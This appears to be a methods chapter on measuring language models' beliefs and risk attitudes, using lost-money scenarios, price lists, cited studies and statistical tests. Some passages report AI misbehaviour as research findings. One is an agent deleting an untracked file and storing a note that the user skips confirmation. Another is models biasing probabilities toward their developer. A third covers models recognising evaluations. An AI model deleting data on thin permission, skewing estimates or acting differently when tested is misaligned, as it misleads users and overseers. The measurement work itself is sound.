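The agent may also infer from a backup that the folder is valuable, since people tend to back up what they value. To weaken that inference, the tool's output could state that the server copies a random half of its folders each week, and that this one was or wasn't among them. Research on planning once treated reversibility as a yes-or-no property, and *POLAR* (2026) describes how later work made it a matter of degree. The agent version of the graded series would also treat it as a matter of degree,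 stating that restores from this server succeed in 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of tests.

The backup line belongs in the tool's output because an agent might take a user's remark about backups as permission to delete. In one scenario from *The Memory Trap* (2026), the tool's output likewise describes a to-do file as untracked and "not reversible". The agent asks whether the user is sure, and the user tells it to just handle the task. The agent then deletes the file and saves a note that this user prefers decisions without confirmation. Such a note could affect every later run, so the tester has to clear the agent's memory between runs. She should also count requests for confirmation separately from refusals, because an agent that asks may be willing to delete the folder once it knows more.

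A version with numbers alone would show how the agent chooses without either description. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five language models scenarios that described the same probabilities in different words, and then a purely mathematical form of the decision. For the file task, the mathematical form would offer a gain of 5 with a 10% chance of losing 100, or of losing 1. The comparison is fair only if the verbal scenarios also state those values. Otherwise, an agent that refuses to delete the folder but accepts the equivalent gamble may simply think the folder is worth more than 100.

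## Measuring an AI system's beliefs and its risk attitude separately

Even with careful wording, a model may doubt that the loss fund will pay, and the silent cells deliberately leave its belief open. So the tester has to ask the model what it believes about recovery, check that its choices depend on that belief, and measure its risk attitude separately with gambles in which nothing has gone missing.

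### Asking for a probability

The question has to specify what counts as recovery and by when. For the boat tour, it could be "What is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that by noon tomorrow you will get back the $50 value of what you lost?" This wording works for both the bill and the ticket, and it excludes a bill that turns up next month.

The belief prompt in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains the evidence and the event, but no actions or payoffs. The researchers sent it in a fresh session five times per case and averaged the answers. Leaving out the payoffs is sensible because a model shown a large penalty for error may adjust its estimate to be cautious, and the tester would then record that caution as a belief. But averaging can hide differences between runs. A model that answers 0% in half its runs and 60% in the other half averages 30%, an answer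 it never gave, so the tester should keep the individual answers too.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether the probabilities a model states depend on how it is asked. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the chance of an illness, sometimes adding that answers would be penalized by their squared error. Under that rule, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The added instruction changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 about as much as asking again did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's answers much more.

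They also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with each other. In the lost bill example, a model might give a 40% chance that a passer-by picks up the bill, a 20% chance of getting it back if so, and a 5% chance if not. Its overall chance of getting the bill back should then be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%, so an answer of 30% would contradict its other answers. The models' answers about patients were usually much less consistent than those of a statistical model trained on the true frequencies.

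### Before the choice, after it, or in a separate session

Asking about recovery before the choice suggests to the model that the money might come back. A model that would not have considered this may now take it into account, or may choose whatever fits the estimate it has just given. The tester could then find an effect of belief on choice that the question created. Asking afterwards does not affect the choice but may distort the reported belief, since the model can pick an estimate that justifies what it did. Claus and Walch raised the same worry about Mandel's experiment.

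Yamin and colleagues used a separate session because it avoids both problems. The disadvantage is that the belief comes from one run and the choice from another. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about each case five separate times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. A model may therefore give a high probability of getting the bill back in one session and a lower one in the next.

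One remedy, based on Smolin and Wilder's method, is to let the model think about the situation, copy the conversation, and ask for the belief in one copy and the choice in the other. Neither answer can then affect the other, and both follow from the same reasoning. When Smolin and Wilder did this, stated probabilities generally predicted decisions better, sometimes much better, than when the two came from different reasoning. But they began by telling the models to reason about how likely the event was. In the boat tour, that would again bring up recovery, so a neutral instruction to think through the situation is safer.

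The tester can also measure whether asking about recovery affects the model's choice by asking about it first in only some of the runs. If the model buys a ticket in 80% of runs without the question and 65% of runs with it, the question has changed the choice.

### Do models act on the probabilities they state?

A model's stated probability is useful only if it is related to the model's decisions. Yamin and colleagues tested for this relationship on four diagnosis tasks, using Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. In one session the model gave the probability that a patient was ill, and in another it diagnosed the patient as ill or well, or declined to decide.

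The researchers reasoned that if a model's stated probability reflected all its information about the patient, its decision would not further help predict who was really ill. The decision did help in all 16 combinations of task and model, so the stated probabilities left out some of the models' information. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama, and by 5% or 6% for the other models.

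They also checked whether decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations. In six others, the results were compatible with no shift at some point on the scale. In the remaining one, Llama's diagnoses of children with fever, the decisions shifted in the wrong direction.

Smolin and Wilder found closer agreement in newer models. They collected three stated probabilities and 13 decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could predict held-out answers. It predicted them well for the most capable models and poorly for weak ones. For the best models, one plainly stated probability gave over 90% of the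 predictive power of all the other answers combined.

Predicting a decision well doesn't mean the model applies its probability correctly. Smolin and Wilder also compared equivalent instructions, such as acting whenever the chance exceeds 20% and deciding whether to take a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take the bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion.

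*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a less favourable result. Models could answer an exam question or abstain, and the researchers varied the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But they failed to abstain when they should have, and their average score on hard questions fell below zero. An observer who saw only the choices might call these models risk seeking, but they may not have used their own probabilities when deciding whether to answer.

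In the boat tour, the graded series can show whether the model accepts a stated chance and whether it acts on it. A model told that the fund repays 25% of claims should estimate its own chance of repayment at about 25%. If its reported probability rises with the stated one but it keeps buying 80% of the time, it has accepted the information without acting on it. If neither changes, it may have ignored the fund. Yamin and colleagues' test for hidden knowledge can't be used here because it requires knowing what really happened, and there is no fact about whether a fictional bill turned up.

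None of these checks can prove that a reported belief is sincere. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass. Offering the model a bet on recovery wouldn't prove sincerity either. The identification problem remains, because the bet's value to the model depends on how much it values money in each outcome.

### From a price list to a certainty equivalent

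To measure risk attitude, the tester states every probability so that the model has to guess as little as possible. A common method is a price list, which compares one gamble with a series of guaranteed amounts. Suppose the gamble offers a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and a model chooses as follows.

| Sure amount offered | Model's choice |
|---|---|
| $10 | Gamble |
| $20 | Gamble |
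| $30 | Gamble |
| $40 | Sure amount |
| $50 | Sure amount |

The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the model values as much as the gamble. Here it lies between $30 and $40, so $35 is a reasonable estimate. The gamble pays $50 on average, so the model gives up about $15 to avoid the risk. If it follows expected utility theory and the utility of winning x dollars is x raised to some power a, then

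0.5 × 100^a = 35^a,

which gives a ≈ 0.66. Risk neutrality would be a = 1.

The tester should vary which option comes first and put each row in its own session, since a model that sees the whole list may switch in the middle just because that looks reasonable. Over repeated runs, the certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model takes the gamble half the time. The tester can also ask the model how likely it thinks payment is, because a model that distrusts the offer will look risk averse.

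One list can't determine the shape of a risk attitude. A model that values every dollar equally but treats a 50% chance as 35% would also give $35. A second list, for a 10% chance of $100, partly separates these two explanations. The curve with a = 0.66 predicts a certainty equivalent of about $3. If the model answers $12, the curve is wrong, and the model probably gives small chances extra weight, as people do in prospect theory. A third list should involve losses, since the boat tour begins with one and an attitude to gains may not carry over to losses.

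The tester can then combine the two measurements. Suppose a model with a = 0.66 also says there is a 30% chance of getting the lost $50 back. If the same curve applies to the $100 left in the story, the buying rule implies that, with this belief, the tour must be worth at least about $47.50 for the model to buy it, instead of $50. A much larger drop in willingness to buy once the bill has burned would need another explanation.

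### Fifty models and five methods

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) measured the risk preferences of 50 language models in five ways, asking each model every question 100 times.

| Method | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct question | Calls itself risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse |
| Questionnaire | Rates its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 |
| Gneezy-Potters | Decides how much of $10 to put into a risky bet |
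| Eckel-Grossman | Picks one of six even-chance gambles, from a sure $28 to one paying $2 or $70 |
| Investment | Divides $100 between a share index fund and Treasury bonds |

The models' investments ranged from nothing to everything, and some models from the same family differed sharply. Ouyang and colleagues also multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100. The models' rankings at the original stakes explained 73% and 95% of the variation in rankings at the higher stakes in the investment task, but only 45% to 64% in the other two tasks with money.

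Agreement between the methods was only partial. Ouyang and colleagues compared how often a model called itself risk-loving or risk-averse with its answers to the other four questions. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving put more into the Gneezy-Potters bet, but calling themselves risk-averse made no significant difference there. In the Eckel-Grossman and investment tasks, only calling themselves risk-averse made a significant difference. The significant relationships were all in the expected direction, but this is weaker than Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that self-descriptions reliably carry over into decisions.

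Some of the disagreement may come from beliefs about details that the questions don't specify. In the Gneezy-Potters question, the model has a 67% chance of losing its bet and otherwise wins "two and a half times" the bet. If the winner also gets the stake back, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, and a risk-neutral model should bet all $10. If the two and a half times includes the stake, each dollar bet loses about 17 cents on average, and it should bet nothing. The investment question gives past returns, so the answer also depends on what the model expects from the stock market. Only the Eckel-Grossman gambles state all the relevant information.

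Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of the Mistral 7B model on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers, and its average Gneezy-Potters bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. When they instructed it to be risk-loving, it bet nothing. Across five models, a 10% rise in scores on ethics questions went with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking. They describe this as greater risk aversion, but they also report that Mistral's score on a test of sentiment fell from 70% to 17%, and suggest that the model may have become more pessimistic, which would be a change in belief if the pessimism was about the odds. The other four models showed no such drop in sentiment, so pessimism can't be the whole explanation. But they didn't ask any of the models to estimate its chance of winning, so the results can't separate a change in belief from a change in risk attitude.

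### A utility curve that has to fit

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, show how much the choice of method can matter. They gave six small open models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use, and all six rated "average" in risk tolerance. In one item, the options range from $1,000 in cash to a 5% chance of $100,000, with higher scores for riskier choices. The 5% chance is worth $5,000 on average, so a risk-neutral model should choose it and would get the top score for risk-taking.

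They then had the models choose between pairs of randomly generated lotteries and fitted a range of utility functions to the choices. Models with similar questionnaire scores needed quite different functions. The best function predicted 94% of new choices for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but only 60% for a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek R1, where guessing at random would get 50%. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers often interpret a fitted curve without checking how well it predicts. For the second model, a figure such as a = 0.66 would describe very little of its behavior.

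Another of their experiments suggests that a model's risk attitude and its perception of risk may change together. They trained models to choose between lotteries according to a given utility function, then gave them a questionnaire about everyday activities. The model with the most risk-seeking training scored highest on willingness to take financial risks. It also rated risky activities as less risky than the other models did. The training data stated every probability, so it gave the model no new information about how dangerous those activities are. Either the training changed the model's beliefs as well as its attitude, or a rating of how "risky" something is partly measures attitude. Either possibility is a problem for any study that uses such ratings to measure beliefs.

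### From danger ratings to decisions

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, made the most direct attempt to separate an AI system's beliefs from its risk attitude. They describe a decision as a sequence in which an agent makes observations, forms a factual belief about what is happening, forms a "contextual belief" about how dangerous the situation is, and then decides. They treat the last step, from perceived danger to decision, as the agent's risk attitude. They collected factual beliefs but did not analyse them.

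Six models each completed 100 trials of three tasks, and 100 people did the same tasks on a screen.

| Task | Danger rating, 0 to 100 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a drone across a grid with walls and hidden wind | Danger of the environment, rated after the flight | Balance of up-and-down moves against forward moves |
| Assess a patient whose vital signs keep changing | Patient's risk, as last reported before the decision | Urgency level from 1 to 5 |
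| Invest after seeing 60 steps of price history | Market risk, in the same reply as the decision | Split between low-, medium- and high-volatility assets |

Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the most aggressive. They then fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how the chances of falling in each category change with the danger rating. If x is the rating divided by 100 and Y is the category, the model is

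log[P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)] = θₖ − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The four θ values set the boundaries between categories. The slope β measures "risk sensitivity", and a more negative β means decisions become cautious more quickly as perceived danger rises.

The fitted model gives an average category E(x) for each danger rating. Their index of risk attitude is the area under that curve,

AUC = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

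which can range from 1 to 5. An agent that chose category 4 below a rating of 50 and category 2 above it would score 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. So would an agent that chose category 3 whatever the danger, which is why they report sensitivity separately.

A further 90 trials per model and task repeated identical conditions, and most models gave similar ratings and decisions each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly consistent. Qwen3 Max's danger ratings varied widely in the drone task, and Grok 4 was the least consistent in its decisions, making its most common choice at a given danger level only 66% of the time in the patient task.

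The main claim is that a model's risk attitude carries over from one task to another. The table ranks the models by AUC, with 1 being the most cautious.

| Model | Patient | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3 Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

The models rank in the same order on the patient and investment tasks, so Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, is 1.00 for that pair (p = 0.003). Tau is only 0.33 (p = 0.469) between the drone task and either of the others, because Grok 4 moves from most cautious to most aggressive. Without Grok 4, all three orders are identical, and Sun and colleagues base their claim about the three tasks on this agreement.

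Dropping the one model that doesn't fit makes agreement easier to get. If the models' order on the drone task were random, five models chosen in advance would match their order on the other tasks about 0.8% of the time. If the worst-fitting of six models could be dropped, the remaining five would match about 3.6% of the time. The pattern is still unlikely to be luck, but the evidence is weaker than "perfect concordance" suggests, and one exception among six models is a lot for a general rule. Even in the paper's own analysis, the models' order on risk sensitivity did not stay the same across tasks.

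The people varied much more than the models, which clustered near the human average. Sun and colleagues attribute this to alignment training, though they didn't test that explanation. Some of the difference would arise anyway, since 100 people will usually cover a wider range than six models. Each person also had at most 15 minutes per task, so the individual human estimates are probably noisier.

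### Do danger ratings measure beliefs?

Sun and colleagues say that one can distinguish a model that misreads risk from one that prefers it only by "holding contextual belief constant." Their experiment doesn't quite do this. They varied the environment, recorded the danger rating each agent gave, and compared decisions at similar ratings. But the environment can also affect decisions in ways that don't depend on perceived danger. In the drone task, the wind pushes the drone sideways along its route, and up-and-down moves count as cautious. A map full of walls forces the drone to move up and down, and may also lead the model to rate the flight as dangerous. Cautious moves and danger ratings would then rise together even if perceived danger had no effect on how the model flew.

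The drone task is even harder to interpret because the model rated the danger after the flight, when it had seen a summary that included the number of collisions, the remaining battery and the reason the flight ended. A model that flew recklessly and hit several walls might rate the environment as dangerous because of its own flying, in which case its decisions would have affected its measured belief. The other two tasks avoid this problem, and their rankings agree for all six models. In the investment task, though, the model gave the rating and the allocation in one reply, so it could have made one fit the other.

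A more serious difficulty is that models may use the 0 to 100 scale differently. Imagine two models that hold the same beliefs and make the same decision in every situation, except that one always rates the danger 20 points higher. When both report 60, the model that gives higher ratings is in a milder situation, so it acts more boldly. Its AUC will be higher and it will appear more aggressive, although the two models behave identically. If it does this in every task, it will also rank similarly across tasks. A stable habit of giving high or low numbers could therefore produce the stability that Sun and colleagues attribute to risk attitude.

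The rating also combines several judgements. A model may rate a patient 70 because death is fairly likely, because death would be terrible, or because it can't be undone. It may rate a market 70 because prices swing a lot, although an investor who waits may recover the loss. Two models could agree on every probability and still give different ratings because one gives more weight to permanence. How much weight to give severity or permanence is partly a matter of preference. In the patient task, the decision is also a rating, on a five-point scale of urgency, so going from "belief" to decision may involve little more than converting one scale to another.

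The tester could address these problems by telling the models how likely a loss is and whether it is recoverable. In a revised drone task, the tester would tell every model that 20% of flights on the short route end in a crash and none on the long route do. In half of the scenarios, an insurer replaces a crashed drone the next morning, and in the other half nobody does. Differences between models within either half would then be much better evidence of risk attitude. The tester could also ask for a danger rating and, in a separate session, the probability of a crash. If the rating is higher when nobody replaces the drone but the stated probability stays at 20%, the rating reflects permanence as well as the chance of a crash.

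## Running the test, analysing the answers and spotting false results

Even with well-written scenarios, a tester can get a false result from how she runs them or counts the answers. She can easily ask a language model the same question a thousand times, and so get a very precise estimate of something other than what she meant to measure.

### Setting up the runs

A sensible order of work is:

1. Write at least 50 stories like the boat tour, with different places, events and prices, and put each one into every cell.
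2. Try out the wording and prices on a few extra stories, then set those stories aside.
3. Register the main comparisons, the number of runs and the decision rule.
4. Fix the model version, the system prompt and the sampling settings, and keep a record of them.
5. Run each scenario in a fresh session, randomising the order of the answer options and of the cells.
6. Run one cell twice, as a check on the method.

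*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) similarly advises researchers to record every prompt, model version and setting. Running the cells in mixed order matters because a provider may update a model partway through the test. If all the cash scenarios ran on Monday and all the ticket scenarios on Thursday, the effect of an update on Tuesday could look like a difference between cash and tickets.

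Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and some testers set it to zero to get steadier answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this unless zero is the setting of interest. Suppose a model's one-word answer is "buy" in 60% of runs when the scenario is lost cash and 46% when it is a lost ticket. At temperature zero the model always gives its most likely answer, so it would answer "buy" in every lost-cash run and in no lost-ticket run, and the gap would grow from 14 percentage points to 100.

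The stories should vary in content, but the model's task should stay the same. Asking for a one-word answer avoids the need for a second model to grade the replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed safety ratings and found that the choice of grading model was the largest source of variation, at 44%.

Registration means writing down the analysis before seeing the main results. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests registering in stages, so that researchers can still revise prompts during a pilot, and disclosing any abandoned prompts. It also recommends choosing a few main comparisons and correcting for their number. The two main comparisons here are silent cash against gone-for-good cash, and gone-for-good cash against gone-for-good ticket. Under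 the Holm correction, the smaller p-value must be below 0.025 and the larger below 0.05.

The decision rule also has to specify what counts as finding no gap, because a result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the test was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets in advance the equivalence bounds within which a difference is too small to matter. With bounds of 5 points either way, the tester could report no meaningful residual gap only if the whole 95% interval lay between −5 and 5.

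The same study compares two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero. The tester can make the same comparison by running the silent cash cell twice. If her analysis often finds a significant difference between the two sets of answers, her margins of error are too small.

### Why 200 answers are not 200 subjects

If the tester runs the boat tour 200 times in each cell, she will know quite accurately how this model answers this story. But she wants to know how it treats lost cash and lost tickets in general, and something peculiar to the boat tour may have affected every answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that fresh answers to one prompt aren't independent in the way that answers from different people are, and that treating them as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

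NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 overview from the US standards agency, makes a related distinction between a model's performance on a fixed set of questions and its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the boat tour story improves only the first estimate. To improve the second, the tester needs more stories and should use the story as her unit of analysis.

The cost of reusing stories depends on how much their purchase rates differ. Let ρ be the correlation between two answers to the same story. It is 0 if every story has the same purchase rate, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a given story. With n answers per story, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives as

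design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1).

If ρ is 0.3, 200 answers to a single story have a design effect of 60.7, so they give about as much information as three answers to different stories. The problem is common in ordinary benchmarks too. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

Repeats still have some use, because they show how consistently the model answers each story. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then cuts the variance of the average by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should therefore usually use her budget for new stories before repeats.

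Even with 200 stories, she learns about only one model. To make a claim about language models in general, she would need to treat models as a unit of analysis as well. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for reliable clustered standard errors at about 50 clusters. With panels of 11 to 20 models, tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time.

### A worked example

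The numbers in this example are invented. A tester collects 200 independent answers in each of three cells, using a different story for every answer.

| Cell | Answers | Would buy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash lost, nothing said about recovery | 200 | 176 | 88% |
| Cash gone for good | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Ticket gone for good | 200 | 92 | 46% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 42 points, as it was in 1981. Telling the model that the cash is gone removes 28 of those points and leaves 14.

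For two independent groups with shares p₁ and p₂ and n answers each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For the 28-point drop, the standard error is √(0.88 × 0.12/200 + 0.60 × 0.40/200), or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about 20 to 36 points. For the residual gap, the standard error is about 4.9 points and the interval is about 4 to 24. Both intervals exclude zero, but the residual gap could still be smaller than the tester's 5-point limit.

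Now suppose she had used fewer stories and repeated each one. With ρ at 0.3 and different stories in each cell, the same percentages would give these intervals:

| Stories per cell | Answers per story | Design effect | Independent answers they are worth | Interval for the 28-point drop | Interval for the 14-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 20 to 36 | 4 to 24 |
| 50 | 4 | 1.9 | 105 | 17 to 39 | 1 to 27 |
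| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 | 12 to 44 | −5 to 33 |

With 20 stories, the drop is still clear, but the residual gap might be zero. A tester who ignored the clustering would have reported an interval of 4 to 24 for that gap and concluded, without enough evidence, that it was above zero.

She can recover some of this precision by using the same stories in every cell. Some stories make buying more tempting after either loss, and subtracting one cell from the other within each story removes that shared effect. Suppose the 20 differences average 14 points and have a standard deviation of 25. The standard error is 25/√20, or 5.6 points. With only 20 stories, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 2.09, so the interval is about 2 to 26 points.

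Showing that a residual gap is negligible takes more data. If the differences varied this much and averaged exactly zero, she would need about 100 stories, run ten times in each cell, for the interval to fit between −5 and 5.

### Matched answers and McNemar's test

McNemar's test is designed for matched yes-or-no answers. Suppose the tester puts the same 200 stories into both gone-for-good cells and runs each once per cell, with these invented results:

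| | Buys after losing ticket | Doesn't buy after losing ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Buys after losing cash | 80 | 40 |
| Doesn't buy after losing cash | 12 | 68 |

The 148 stories with the same answer in both cells reveal nothing about the direction of the gap. The test uses the other 52. If the model had no tendency to treat the two losses differently, these should split about evenly. With b = 40 and c = 12, the test statistic is

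χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = 28²/52 ≈ 15.1,

and a value that large would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tests. The gap is still 14 points, but matching the stories narrows the interval to about 7 to 21. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this test to compare 17 models' answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English, sending each prompt without any conversation history.

When few answers differ between cells, the χ² approximation becomes unreliable. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares text classifiers, switches to the mid-p version of the test when fewer than 20 pairs differ. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends this version as a compromise between exact tests that are too cautious and approximate ones that give too many false positives. If 12 stories differed and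 split nine to three, the exact test would give p = 0.15 and the mid-p version 0.09.

The ordinary test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so it doesn't work if the 200 pairs come from 20 stories run ten times each. A health study, *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, met the same problem when patients and their relatives each answered several questions. It used an adjusted version by Durkalski and colleagues:

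χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ², where dₖ = (bₖ − cₖ)/nₖ.

Here dₖ is the difference in purchase rates for story k. The 20 stories above have an average difference of 14 points and a standard deviation of 25, so the statistic is about 5.0 and p is about 0.03. The ordinary test would have treated the same answers as 200 separate pairs.

The adjusted version has another advantage for language models. Every run is a new session, so there is no natural way to pair cash runs with ticket runs. Pairing them differently changes b + c, and therefore the ordinary statistic, but not each story's difference in purchase rates.

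### What the 28 points measure

Adding the finality statement reduced purchases by 28 points, two thirds of the 42-point effect. This does not establish that a belief in recovery explains that share, because the statement might have changed the model's belief, but it might also have closed a mental account, made the story gloomier or suggested that the right answer was not to buy.

The tester therefore needs the reported beliefs from separate sessions. Suppose the model gives a 2% chance of recovery when the scenario includes no information about recovery, and 1% when the cash has burned. Its reported belief barely changed, so she can't attribute the drop to a change in belief. She also can't conclude that belief had no effect, because the report may not match whatever the model used in its decision.

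Suppose instead that the reported chance falls from 25% to 1%. A change in belief is then a plausible explanation, but it may be too small to account for all 28 points. The graded series, in which the scenario states the chance of repayment, shows roughly how much it could account for. If the model buys in 60% of runs when the stated chance is zero and in 68% when it is 25%, the change in belief explains about 8 points and leaves the other 20 unexplained.

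Reported probabilities can also reflect which outcome a model favours. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in a particular company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was another company, while GPT models showed no such bias. A model that favours a pleasant evening for the theatregoer might similarly overstate her chance of finding the bill, which is another reason to leave the play out of the belief question.

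### Remembered experiments and recognised tests

If a model bought in exactly 88% of runs in one cell and 46% in another, that would suggest it was recalling the published result. A gap between the cells that appears in the original theatre problem but shrinks in new stories is stronger evidence of recall.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) looked for this pattern by running classic psychology experiments with both textbook and invented content. In one, the model had to judge which line matched another in length after several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 46% of trials. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, it did so in only 4%.

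A model may have learned the general pattern of an experiment as well as the particular problem, so new content doesn't remove every effect of memory. Bose found a framing effect of about 2 points in gpt-oss-120B when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the effect rose to 62 points in the textbook problem and 79 in an invented one. The model may have reproduced the usual result of framing experiments. Bose tested only one model on framing and used one scenario of each kind, so the difference between 62 and 79 is weak evidence. Even so, testers should keep words such as "framing" and "mental accounting" out of their prompts and base their conclusions on new stories.

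Even without such words, a model can often tell that it is being tested. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave records of tests and of real use to 12 models and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families tested, the newest model scored highest, so later models may do better.

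These scores measure whether models can detect a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted. Checking a model's reasoning for remarks about a test isn't enough to establish this either, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as Li and colleagues note. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied.

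Whether the model recognises the test matters only if it changes the answer. The tester can check by adding a sentence that says "this is an evaluation" to half of the runs. When Betley and colleagues did this in another of their experiments, the bias they were measuring fell on average. If the gap between the cash and ticket answers changes with the notice, she can't assume it would appear in ordinary use. If the gap stays the same, that is reassuring but inconclusive, since the model may have recognised the test in every run. Placing the choice inside an ordinary task, such as booking an outing for a user, makes recognition less likely.

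### Option order, fixed answers and refusals

Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first or last. A model with no preference about tickets might pick the first option 70% of the time. If "buy" came first in the cash version and last in the ticket version, the tester would find a 40-point gap that had nothing to do with the loss.

The direction of this bias varies between models. In *SCOPE* (2025), several ChatGPT and Llama models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. The problem may be smaller in newer models. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that most models chose about evenly across positions in randomly ordered lists of songs, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly favoured early positions.

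The tester should run each story equally often with the options in both orders. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that a prompt's wording can strengthen or weaken biases of this kind, so even if the order is the same in every cell, the bias may differ between cells and fail to cancel out. If purchase rates within a cell depend heavily on the order, she should report that, because it suggests the model has no firm preference.

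The test can also miss a real difference when a model gives the same answer every time. If the model buys in 100% of runs after either loss, the gap is zero, but it may still treat the losses differently. In Bose's framing experiment, the model took the sure option in nearly every run when the prompt didn't name the experiment, so an effect near zero was almost unavoidable.

The same may be true of Bose's finding that money already spent on a failing project does not influence gpt-oss-120B. The difference was exactly zero in nine of 12 conditions and less than 2 points in the others, which suggests that the model almost always gave the same answer. The scenario stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, so the model had little reason to continue it.

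The remedy is to adjust the event's price or appeal during the pilot until the model buys in roughly 30% to 70% of runs, then keep both fixed. A rating scale can also help. Raising the temperature just to create variation would change the behaviour under study. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that temperature was one of the main reasons for identical answers, so the tester should at least report the temperature used.

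Refusals can create or hide a gap if they are more common in some cells than in others. Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between two groups of people. In one condition, it refused in 24% of runs without an assigned personality and in about 2% of runs with one. Bose's software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

Suppose the model refuses in 20 of 200 runs in the gone-for-good ticket cell and buys in 83 of the other 180. Ignoring the refusals gives a purchase rate of 46%. The rate would be 51.5% if every refusal would otherwise have been a purchase, and 41.5% if none would have been. The purchase rate in the cash cell is 60%, so the residual gap could be anywhere from 8.5 to 18.5 points, before allowing for chance. The tester should publish this range and count refusals as a separate outcome. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures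 of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) counts them separately, using tests like McNemar's to compare how often models fail to answer in Chinese and in English.

### Answering for someone else and explaining afterwards

The boat-tour scenario begins with "You have come to the harbour", but a model has no money and has never been to a harbour, so it may answer by predicting what a typical person would do. In that case, a gap between cash and tickets shows the model's prediction of human behaviour, which may be exaggerated. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments. But language models often produced larger effects than people had, and sometimes produced effects where the original studies had found none.

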